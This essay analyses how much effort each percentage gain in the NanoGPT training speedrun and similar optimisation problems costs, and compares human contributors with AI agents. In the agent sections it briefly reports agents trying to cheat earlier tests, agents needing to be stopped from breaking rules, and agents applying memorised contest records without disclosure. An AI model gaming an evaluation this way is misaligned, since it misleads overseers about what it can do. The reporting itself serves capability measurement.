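If training time could not fall below 60 seconds, the hours of labour needed for each percentage gain would have risen 2.6-fold between records 19 and 82, and METR would probably have noticed. A floor of 40 seconds would have raised them by 55 per cent, and a floor of 20 seconds by only 19 per cent, too little to detect in METR's data. But a 20-second floor, fitted to METR's hours, implies that halving the time from 81.2 seconds to 40.6 would take about 1,400 hours, not much more than forecast if the hours per gain stayed constant, and that the next halving, to 20.3 seconds, would take about 5,500. No further halving would be possible. Constant hours per gain over one doubling of speed are therefore no evidence that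 the next two doublings will take little labour.

Record 93 showed that the contest as a whole had no such floor at 20 seconds. The earlier kind of recipe could still have had one, since a new kind can have a lower floor. But every recipe must have some floor. If each one per cent gain kept taking 16 hours, about 11,700 hours of work after record 82 would bring the entire training run below 0.055 seconds, the time a single training step took on the Yale students' machine. Contributors could make the steps shorter or use fewer of them, but the GPUs would still need time to read some text, do some arithmetic and exchange the results.

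## Returns to effort in other optimisation problems

METR's figures for hours worked on the speedrun cover little more than one doubling of speed, which is too short a span to show whether each further percentage gain normally takes the same amount of work. Other technical problems have longer histories. Many have good records of progress, but few also have records of the work behind it, and both are needed to calculate the work per percentage gain. Where both exist, the work per gain usually rises. In the two technical cases with the best data, it rises so slowly that METR could not have detected a similar rise in the speedrun.

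### Computer chips

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, the percentage growth of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. This is the inverse of the labour needed for each one per cent gain, so that labour doubles when research productivity halves.

The best-known case studied by Bloom, Jones and colleagues is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Companies publish their research spending but not the hours worked, so the 2017 working-paper version of the study divides the spending of about 40 chip companies and equipment makers by the average graduate wage in each year to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number includes spending on equipment and failed projects, whereas METR's hours leave out computing and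 the work of everyone who set no record.

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while transistor counts kept growing at about 35 per cent a year. A one per cent gain therefore took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But the count doubled about 21 times over that period, so the labour per one per cent gain rose by only about 14 per cent with each doubling. This makes β about 0.2. At that rate, a speedrun gain would have taken 18 per cent more labour at record 82 than at record 19.

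The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions and got increases from eightfold to 352-fold. The highest figures come from counting only Intel, or Intel and its rival AMD. Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so its research spending grew far faster than the total. Even so, β stays between 0.14 and 0.39 across the whole range, because transistor counts grew so much that errors in measuring effort have little effect on it. Such errors matter far more in the speedrun, which covers little more than one doubling.

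The yearly fall in research productivity can also give a different impression from the fall per doubling. Research productivity for the whole American economy fell by 5.3 per cent a year, more slowly than the 6.8 per cent for chips. However, the economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year, so β is 3.4, and each doubling of productivity multiplies the labour needed for a further one per cent gain about tenfold. For corn yields, β is 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research is counted.

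Research productivity did not always fall. It rose slightly for cotton on one of two measures, and in two categories of cancer research it rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining. The effort needed for each further gain can therefore stay flat or fall for a few years and then rise steeply.

### Stockfish and its testing log

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, is closer to the speedrun, since volunteers improve a program and a fixed test measures the result. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) compiled seven histories of optimisation to see whether AI had sped any of them up. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. For Stockfish, METR used a series in which every development build plays 20,000 games against the same older version on the same machine. The engine gained about 675 points on the Elo scale, the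 standard measure of chess strength, between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration.

The engine's Elo rose steadily while the effort spent on it grew, so each further gain took more effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the public system where contributors try out changes to the engine, and found that it grew by 23 per cent a year.

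A test is an imperfect unit of labour, because one contributor can submit many small variations in a few minutes while another may think for a week before submitting anything. But the log also covers failed work, because tests run whether or not the change succeeds. METR's method assigns hours only to records, so a month without a record counts as a month without work, and nobody could use such data to check whether more effort leads to more progress.

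Erdil and colleagues first converted Elo into speed, since an engine plays better with more computing time. Each doubling of speed is worth about 99 Elo. They then fitted the version of the Jones equation that raises effort to a power λ, choosing the values that made the observed history most probable. Their model allows for sudden jumps because Stockfish made a large one in 2020, when it began evaluating positions with a small neural network.

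They found a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39. With λ in the equation, r is λ/β, or 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If contributors run a constant number of tests per day, each doubling of speed raises the number of tests needed for a further one per cent by 39 per cent. Running twice as many tests per day speeds up progress by only 31 per cent. To keep improving at the same rate, contributors would have to run about 2.3 times as many tests per day after each doubling of speed.

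A simpler method divides the growth rate of speed, 55 per cent a year, by the growth rate of effort. This gives an r of 2.4, almost three times as high. Erdil and colleagues present the difference as a warning against the simple method, but most of the difference comes from λ. With λ set to 1, as METR in effect does, the simple method implies a β of 0.42, close to the other method's 0.48. The two methods therefore nearly agree on how quickly gains become harder for a team of constant size, but disagree on how much a larger team would help.

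If the same conversion holds for METR's series, 675 Elo is equivalent to a roughly 110-fold speedup, or nearly seven doublings. With β at 0.48, the tests needed for a one per cent gain would have risen about ninefold at a constant daily rate. This estimate is rough, because METR's 50 Elo a year corresponds to slower growth than 55 per cent, and the two series use different test games.

Noise makes small gains hard to check in chess engines as well. One per cent more speed adds about 1.4 Elo, while the standard error of a 20,000-game match between equal opponents is about 1.5 to 2.5 Elo, depending on how many games are drawn. Stockfish's contributors therefore need far more than 20,000 games to confirm a gain of this size, which the speedrun's entrants can check in a few dozen runs.

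### Estimates of r from very little data

For most fields, only an average rate of progress over many years is available. For each of four fields, Erdil and colleagues combined this rate with the number of people publishing papers on the subject. They started with possible values of r from 0.03 to 37 and narrowed this range with Bayes' rule. The table also includes their results for Stockfish and the American economy, with intervals calculated here from the standard errors.

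| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r (90% interval) | β (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.0 (0.2–3.9) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 0.6 (0.1–2.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.3 (0.3–5.0) |
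| Stockfish | about 15 months | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) | 0.48 (0.37–0.58) |
| American economy, 1948–2014 | about 50 years | 0.25 (0.16–0.34) | 5.4 (1.3–9.5) |

(SAT solvers are programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and efficiency there means learning from fewer trials. The interval for the economy's r assumes that research has some positive effect.)

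Computer vision is the closest of these problems to improving a training recipe, because efficiency there means reaching a given accuracy with less computing. The central estimate for β is about 1, which means the labour needed for each further one per cent gain doubles when efficiency doubles. But the estimate is very imprecise, and its interval runs from a 17 per cent rise in that labour per doubling of efficiency to an almost 17-fold rise.

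The high r for SAT solvers has an especially weak basis. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance with a study's finding that progress in algorithms was at least as important as progress in hardware.

Their first concern is how to measure effort. A count of everyone who publishes on computer vision includes many people who never try to make training cheaper. A count of only those who do would probably have grown faster, because it started from a lower base, and faster growth in effort means a lower r. Intel's research shows the same effect, having risen 347-fold while the industry's rose 18-fold.

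A second difficulty is that λ and β are hard to separate when effort and progress both grow smoothly. In the American data, effort and progress have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of observations are worth only about three for this purpose. These data do not even establish that research effort affects productivity (p = 0.13). The Stockfish data do (p = 0.004), because the number of tests rose and fell more independently of progress.

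Even there, effort may follow progress as well as cause it. People may run more tests when a new idea looks promising and lose interest when nothing works, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this. The same problem affects the speedrun. Chip companies planned for a doubling every two years and had to keep paying researchers when ideas were scarce, but speedrun volunteers can stop. Their hours then come mostly from periods when gains were easy, so the measured hours per gain can stay flat even though the next gain would have taken a lot of work.

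### Contests and solvers without a record of effort

For most of METR's seven histories, no one has published a measure of effort. The CIFAR-10 speedrun, which is the most similar to the NanoGPT contest, is a race to train a network on one GPU to classify small images with 94 per cent accuracy. The latest accepted record came from an AI system built by the company Hiverge, which cut the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent. This gain of 26 log points is larger than that of any NanoGPT record between late 2024 and record 92, but according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, it is not outstanding by the standards of the CIFAR-10 contest. No one has counted the hours spent on these records, although METR's method of interviews and a language-model judge would work here too.

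Gurobi, which sells software for planning problems such as scheduling and routing, publishes the speed gains from its releases but not the labour cost of achieving them. Each year it tests the new version against the old one on the same machine and problems. The four releases from 2022 to 2025 were faster by 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent, for a combined speedup of 1.4 times, or about 8 log points a year.

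One weak release is poor evidence of a plateau, as the speedrun's lull in 2025 was, even if the last figure looks like the start of one. A longer comparison is more informative. METR cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace, which reported that some algorithms for this kind of problem had roughly doubled in speed every year, or 69 log points a year. If Gurobi's earlier progress was similar, its development staff would have had to shrink by almost nine-tenths for the labour per log point to stay the same. That is hard to believe of a company still selling the product, so the labour per log point has very probably risen, though only Gurobi could work out by how much.

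### The matrix-multiplication exponent

Matrix multiplication shows that a long plateau can be misleading. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and mathematicians have looked for lower exponents ever since. The lowest exponent that any method can approach for very large matrices is called ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

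| Date | Best proved upper limit on ω | Distance above 9/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 0.557 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 0.126 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.121 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.121 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 0 |

The matrix multiplication exponent fell by only 0.004 from 1990 to 2024. All the improvements of the past 40 years used the laser method, which starts from one well-understood multiplication problem and works out how much matrix multiplication large copies of it contain. Researchers refined the method by solving ever larger optimisation problems. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) increased the number of adjustable values in the optimisation from about 25,000 to 7 million, and used AlphaEvolve, an AI system, to improve their search program. They lowered the exponent by 0.00016.

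Even without a count of hours, these returns are strongly diminishing. At the average pace since 1990, the exponent would have taken another thousand years to reach 2.25. On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that 2.25 is achievable.

The new method starts from a fast way to multiply polynomials. Multiplying a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes a × b multiplications term by term, but only a + b − 1 if one evaluates both at a + b − 1 points, multiplies the two values at each point and reconstructs the product from the results. OpenAI's proof turns large batches of these polynomial products into matrix products. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) soon extended the result to every number system in which one can divide, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructed an explicit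 algorithm.

The plateau near 2.37 was a limit of the laser method, as specialists had suspected. The 2018 blog post *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* discussed work by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams on how far the known approaches could go. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record as the last the method would produce, but four more tiny improvements followed.

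Amanov and colleagues then proved a similar limit for the new method, whose ingredients cannot give an exponent below 9/4. This left open whether 9/4 was just another plateau. On 24 November OpenAI released a second AI-generated proof, that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The formal version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply. Strassen had shown in 1973 that, for ordinary numbers, allowing division as well does not change the exponent. The second proof works by contradiction. A faster algorithm would allow a network that checks whether all the words in a list are different to be shrunk repeatedly, until it was smaller than such a network can be.

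Maier suggests that this explains why decades of work stalled near 2.37. It explains why nobody reached 2, but the work stalled 0.12 above the true limit because the laser method was too weak. Anyone who had estimated the limit from results up to 2024 would have put it near 2.37.

The size of the final step depends on the unit. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the progress from 1990 to 2024 is worth about 4 log points and the step to 9/4 about 112. Both numbers are higher for larger matrices. In practice, both gains are close to zero, because the constant factors are so large that nobody uses these methods. Speedruns are timed in actual seconds, so they do not have this problem.

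### Where a training recipe differs

All these problems have a score that is easy to check, and in several of them long periods of refinement ended with a change of approach. The changes were a neural network in Stockfish, polynomials in matrix multiplication and a table of hints in the speedrun. A labour cost calculated from refinements is useful to a team that plans to continue refining, but it can't be used to predict when the next change of approach will come or how much work it will take.

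Speedrun contributors benefit more from outside research than chip companies do. The chip study counts research spending across most of the industry, including suppliers, so few of the companies' ideas can come from research it leaves out. Speedrun contributors owe about two-thirds of their later progress to ideas imported or adapted from other people's research. If the supply of published research grows, their own hours per gain can stay flat even as the field as a whole spends more and more on each gain. The β of 0.2 for chips and the β near zero for the speedrun therefore measure different things, and the speedrun's would probably be higher if it included outside research.

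No one has proved a lower limit for training time comparable to the 9/4 limit for matrix multiplication, so a run of small gains could mean that no training recipe can be much faster, or only that recipes of the current kind cannot.

The available cases also over-represent problems that kept improving. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an analysis of many classes of algorithms found that close to half saw practically no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades. For these problems, a further one per cent gain either required more effort than anyone was willing to spend or was impossible. Such problems rarely attract a contest or a yearly benchmark, so they are missing from every estimate of β above.

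## What a one per cent gain costs when AI agents search for it

AI agents can search for the same kinds of gains as people do. An agent here is a language model that works on a problem by itself for hours or days. It reads the code, changes something, runs the training program and uses the result to decide what to try next. Whoever runs an agent pays for the text it reads and writes and for the GPUs that run its experiments, but pays it no wage.

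### The expenditure horizon

Agents tend to find their easiest improvements early and then slow down, whereas people have kept finding gains on the speedrun at a roughly steady price. Which of them is cheaper therefore depends on the budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement, above which the human achieves more. If s_A(x) is the gain that an agent makes with x dollars, and s_H(x) is the gain that people make with the same money, the horizon is the largest x for which

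s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

For the speedrun, METR draws s_H as a straight line that rises by one per cent for every $2,500. If an agent spends $500 on its first one per cent gain and $4,500 on its second, its horizon is $5,000, because people would also need $5,000 for a two per cent gain.

Nobody should spend $5,000 on that agent, though. The second one per cent costs $4,500, and people would find it for $2,500. METR therefore also defines a cost saving, the largest difference between what people would charge for the agent's gain and what the agent costs:

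max over x of [p × s_A(x) − x],

where p is the human price of a one per cent gain. In the example the saving is $2,000, all of it from the first $500. The difference is largest where the next dollar buys the same gain from either, which is also the point at which to stop paying for the agent.

Both measures depend on the human price p, which sets the slope of the human line. They also require the human and agent curves to cross, as they did in 2024 in *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, which gave people and agents seven research-engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. If agents ever do better at every budget, the horizon will no longer exist, and METR suggests pricing their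 gains directly, as it does for people.

### The apple-picking model

The model by Cunningham and Shetty, whose human half explained how a price can stay flat, also explains why the curves cross. People can reach every apple on the tree, but agents can reach only a share λ of them, the low ones. Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which a dollar finds apples within reach. The share of apples left on the tree is then

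λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H).

Both kinds of spending deplete the low apples, but only human spending depletes the high ones. The next dollar spent on agents finds λ r_A e^(−r_A x_A) of the apples. Spent on people, it finds r_H [λ e^(−r_A x_A) + 1 − λ]. (Both expressions also contain the factor e^(−r_H x_H), which cancels.) Setting them equal gives the budget at which to switch from agents to people:

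x̄ = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)].

Suppose that agents can reach 30 per cent of the possible improvements and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that people working alone would need $100,000 to find 63 per cent of all improvements, which makes r_H equal to 1/100,000. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.3 × 4 / 0.7, or 1.71, and its logarithm is 0.54. Since 1/r_A is $20,000, the switch from agents to people comes after about $10,800 of spending. By then the agents have found 42 per cent of the improvements within their reach, or 12.5 per cent of all improvements. People would have needed $13,400 for the same result, so using agents first has saved $2,600.

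| Share within agents' reach (λ) | Agents' speed per dollar, relative to people | Switch to people at | Expenditure horizon | Cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | $10,800 | $22,900 | $2,600 |
| 0.3 | 20 | $10,500 | $35,600 | $20,100 |
| 0.6 | 5 | $35,800 | $90,000 | $33,500 |

With the numbers in the top row, the horizon is more than twice the sensible budget and nearly nine times the saving. Making the agents four times as fast per dollar hardly changes how much to spend on them, but it raises the saving almost eightfold. Even free agents could save no more than $35,700, which is what people would charge for the 30 per cent of improvements that agents can reach. Agents with this reach are not worth starting unless they are at least 3.3 times as fast per dollar as people, because people can search the whole tree.

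The model also shows why a second agent adds less than a second person. In the top row, an agent and a person each find 20 per cent of the improvements with $22,900. With another $22,900, the person finds a further 16 per cent, but the agent only 6.5 per cent.

A sharp line between reachable and unreachable improvements is a simplification. A human discovery can put new improvements within an agent's reach, as record 62's table did for the people who later tuned it, and a better model raises λ. Cunningham and Shetty were also unsure how much agents could contribute. They estimated the contribution for March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one passage and about a month in another.

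### METR's runs from record 78

METR tested six models on the speedrun, starting from record 78, which had a training time of about 85.6 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including model fees and GPU time, and had constant access to 32 H100s. METR asked the agents to test each idea with a few training runs and confirm promising ones with eight. Its software prompted them to continue, because agents often stop before they have tried very hard.

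Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so METR let them edit only one file. A protected program kept the time, calculated the loss from the model's raw output and checked that the model was untrained at the start.

METR re-ran the agents' solutions and found that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were only noise. The other four models made real progress, with horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, gaining about 1.5 per cent with a horizon of $3,300, while GPT-5.5 gained about one per cent with a horizon of $2,300. At METR's wage, those two horizons equal 22 and 15 hours of human work, less than the week that Cunningham and Shetty had suggested.

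If both runs used their full $10,000, a one per cent gain cost about $6,700 with Opus 4.8 and $10,000 with GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 for people. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its own set-up, which gave agents little reason to economise because 32 GPUs were always available. It expects a better set-up to lower the cost without changing the horizon much, because the agents' progress had nearly levelled off. The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending. Each doubling of the budget therefore buys about the same improvement, and the price of the next gain rises in proportion to the money already spent.

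METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes he would accept. He liked one by GPT-5.5, which had studied its training logs, noticed a delay in feeding text to the GPUs and rewritten that part of the program, for a gain of about 0.4 per cent. He also approved of Opus 4.8's main improvement, worth 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. It shortened the schedule from 1,450 steps to 1,390 and gave a larger share of them to the last stage, which trains on long stretches of text.

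The maintainer would have rejected some of the agents' ideas as brittle because they fit only one recipe and one target. For example, Opus 4.8 made the run continue past the end of its schedule until the loss reached the target, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer considered about 70 per cent of the ideas acceptable but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings.

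The acceptable changes account for about 60 per cent of the gain from Opus 4.8, or 0.9 per cent of training time, and about half of the gain from GPT-5.5, or 0.5 per cent. People would have charged about $2,250 for the Opus 4.8 changes and $1,250 for the GPT-5.5 changes. On the other hand, record 78 was a hard place to start, because it already contained improvements that other agents had found. In the apple-picking model, earlier agents' work leaves less for later agents to find but does not slow people down in the same way.

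### How the horizon depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human price.

| Human price of a one per cent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the order of the models as roughly preserved, but it reverses at $1,000. At that price, only the very beginning of the runs counts, and GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead then.

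Dividing each horizon by the human price gives the agent's gain at the crossing. For Opus 4.8, this gain is 0.12 per cent at a human price of $1,000, 1.3 per cent at $2,500 and 1.4 per cent at $10,000. METR expected the gain to be more stable than the horizon. That holds between $2,500 and $10,000, but the gain rises elevenfold between $1,000 and $2,500. If human labour is cheap, people overtake the agent before it finds its main improvements.

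Underestimating the human price therefore matters less than overestimating it. If background thinking raises the price to $5,500, Opus 4.8's horizon is between $7,300 and $7,900, and its gain at the crossing hardly changes. The $14,400 in the bottom row is more than METR's spending limit for a run, so that figure is based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more with the extra money.

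### Agents in the official history

The four AI systems credited in the speedrun's official history are specialised research systems built by small companies or teams. In record 32, Hiverge's system improved how the code divides work among GPUs, partly by replacing slow Python loops with library calls, and gained about 1.2 per cent. In record 60, Intology's Locus gained about 0.9 per cent by combining two GPU operations to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. In record 69, Aster Lab's system made a kernel use memory more efficiently.

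Record 72, from Dualverse AI's Station, raised the lowest learning rate in the schedule and began training on shorter sequences. Station also found that one of the recipe's settings had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR classified all four changes as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. Cunningham and Shetty contrast them with human inventions such as Muon and Paired Head Attention. But METR points out that four randomly chosen human records from the same period could easily have looked similar, so the four changes are weak evidence that agents find only shallow improvements. The teams' spending is unknown, so the records provide no evidence of what the changes cost.

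### Karpathy's autoresearch

Gains can be much cheaper on recipes that fewer people have tuned. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his small language-model project. In this experiment, called autoresearch, each trial trained a model for about five minutes on one H100, and the agent kept the changes that lowered the loss. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent.

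At five minutes each, 700 trials take 58 hours. A GPU-hour costs about $3. Karpathy paid about $73 for 3.04 hours on eight H100s, according to a January post that Willison (2026) quotes, and Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, reports paying $2.90 per GPU-hour for newer B200s. The trials therefore cost about $175, or $15 per one per cent gain, excluding model fees.

Karpathy had tuned nanochat by hand without finding these improvements, and he considered all of them real. Most were modest, such as new constants for the optimiser and a multiplier inside attention. But some of the successful changes only altered the random seed, which cannot make a recipe better, so part of the measured gain was probably luck. Even if half the gain was luck, each one per cent would have cost only about $30 in computing. People paid roughly $190 for the same gain in the speedrun's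 early phase, when they too were catching up with known techniques.

### Prime Intellect's runs in May 2026

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a search on a third track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants may change only the optimiser, the schedules, the initial parameter values and some related settings. For two weeks, the company ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on machines that would otherwise have been idle. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, and processed 23.9 billion tokens. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

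At $3 an hour, the GPU time was worth about $42,000. (An H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the same rate should be roughly right.) The cost of each one per cent gain depends mostly on the starting point. From the track's reference recipe, at 3,500 steps, the agents gained 17.8 log points at about $2,400 each, almost exactly METR's price for human labour. But this comparison makes the agents look better than they were, because people had already published a recipe that needed 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Measured from that recipe, the agents gained 9.6 log points at $4,400 each.

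Even that figure includes gains that came from other people's work. While the agents were searching, human contributors reduced the record from 3,225 to 2,990 steps and published their methods. The agents' last wave of experiments started from this newer work and gained two log points. Dividing the whole $42,000 by two gives $21,000 per log point, but this overstates the cost because the earlier waves also set records at the time. The last wave accounted for 40 per cent of the training runs. If it also used 40 per cent of the GPU time, it cost about $17,000, or $8,200 per one per cent gain. This estimate excludes model fees, but is close to the cost of METR's runs with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

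Cutting steps by one per cent is not the same as cutting time by one per cent, as the Yale students' record showed. The track has no time limit, so an optimiser can do far more arithmetic per step. The winning recipe included SOAP, which maintains and updates extra matrices for many of the network's weights. The track also excludes faster kernels and changes to the architecture, two of the main ways to save time. METR's $2,500 figure is therefore not the right human cost for this track, and an expenditure horizon cannot be calculated from these runs.

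Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check the agents' progress but also to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. At ten minutes each, the interventions would have taken about 17 hours of labour, worth about $2,500 at METR's wage. Claude Code repeatedly stopped to wait for instructions, and spent about 22 hours of the first wave waiting. Codex kept going but sometimes tested the same few settings for hours.

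In one wave, Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas, ruling out known methods and combinations of them. The agents made 335 training runs without improving on the baseline. The most useful ideas in the other waves came from people. Claude Code found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that became central to its record, only because a restart made it look at the contest's latest submissions.

### A test without the internet

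Later in 2026, the company repeated the experiment on a larger scale and cut the agents off from the internet. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200s. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and were told only that a better one existed. The human record was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 came closest, with 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, followed by Opus 5 with 2,920.

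Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after 24 hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that first day cost about $580, or $65 per one per cent gain. Over the remaining 7.7 days, the agent made a slightly larger gain for about $4,400, or $450 per one per cent, roughly seven times the first day's rate.

| Search | Unit | Starting point | Log points gained | Cost | Cost per one per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Opus 4.8 | seconds | record 78 | 1.5 | $10,000 | $6,700 |
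| METR, GPT-5.5 | seconds | record 78 | 1.0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | time to match GPT-2 | his own recipe | 11.7 | $175 | $15 |
| Prime Intellect, May, last wave | steps | 2,990 | 2.0 | $17,000 | $8,200 |
| Fable 5, first day | steps | 3,290 | 8.9 | $580 | $65 |
| Fable 5, next 7.7 days | steps | 3,010 | 9.9 | $4,400 | $450 |

(Only METR's costs include model fees. METR's rows assume that the runs used their full budgets.)

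The price of a one per cent gain varies several hundredfold, mainly because the starting points differ. Gains are cheaper when a recipe still lacks known techniques than when many people have already added them. None of the models in the offline test found a fundamentally new method, and every technique that worked resembled a published one. The costs for Fable 5 are somewhat too low, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising. Counting two discarded runs of one day each would add about $1,150.

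Almost all the models had similar ideas, but the better ones wasted fewer experiments. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a table of the results, Fable 5 gained 18.8 log points from 811 experiments, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 7.8 from 963. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single noisy run or because their own code had crashed. Stronger ones kept weak but promising results for further tests and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

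In 42 runs, agents discovered that repeating a recipe with the same random seed gives a slightly different loss, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so the agents could detect smaller gains for the same money by comparing two recipes on one shared seed.

### Discovery and memory

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed hints. A year later, METR had the opposite problem when it first started its agents from record 12, the five-minute recipe of November 2024. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could already recall some of the later records, and named records 13, 14 and 18 when asked. During one run, Opus 4.7 wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and then applied them.

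An agent that remembered every record from 13 to 78 could gain about 126 log points without discovering anything, so METR did not use these runs as evidence. METR chose record 78 because most of the models had finished training before it appeared. Opus 4.8 finished training afterwards, but none of the models, including Opus 4.8, could name any records after 78.

That check is reassuring but incomplete. In the runs from record 12, GPT-5.5 used changes very similar to records 18, 22 and 24 without mentioning where they came from, and METR could not tell whether it had remembered them. A model can also benefit from training on the speedrun without remembering any particular record. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train models on it. If they do, the agents will perform better on this contest than on a new problem.

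An agent that applies published research to the speedrun, such as an optimiser from a paper, is doing what many human contributors did. The comparison becomes unfair only when the agent already knows that the idea works on this exact recipe, because it then avoids the failed attempts that account for most of the human labour.

Researchers cannot completely avoid both problems by choosing another record, because agents may give memorised answers if the record is old, and a recent record already contains other agents' improvements.

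### Inventing a method, and newer models

Refinements and inventions may take very different amounts of effort. In May, the two agents that Prime Intellect tested set records by tuning and combining known methods, but gained nothing in the wave that required new ideas. This result fits a large λ for refinements and a small one for inventions, although that wave made up only about 3 per cent of the training runs.

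Fable 5 later closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's offline test, but it too relied on techniques similar to published ones. The cost of a one per cent gain from refinements is therefore a poor guide to the cost of having an agent invent a method as novel as Muon.

METR's July horizons cover no model newer than Opus 4.8, and agents have improved since. On the first day of Prime Intellect's offline test, Fable 5 gained 2.6 times as many log points as Opus 4.8. If the same ratio held for seconds at record 78, Fable 5's horizon would be about $8,600. This is a rough guess, because ratios between models differ across the two tests. Opus 4.8 gained twice as much as GPT-5.5 on the first day of Prime Intellect's test, but its horizon in METR's test was only 1.4 times as large.

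METR (2026) rated Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with a checkable result. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of the contest, and on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Progress is slower on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. A speedrun is close to the best case for agents because it gives them a single number to minimise.

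### People and agents together

METR's horizon compares an agent working alone with people working alone, but most researchers now use agents as assistants. A person can supply the unusual idea and leave the tuning to an agent. If people use the help sensibly, a person and an agent together should produce more per dollar than either alone. METR thinks an experiment to test this would be very informative but hard to organise.

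METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of such an experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to use Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6. At $150 an hour, the same improvement cost $1,200 in labour with Opus 4.6 and about $660 with Fable 5.

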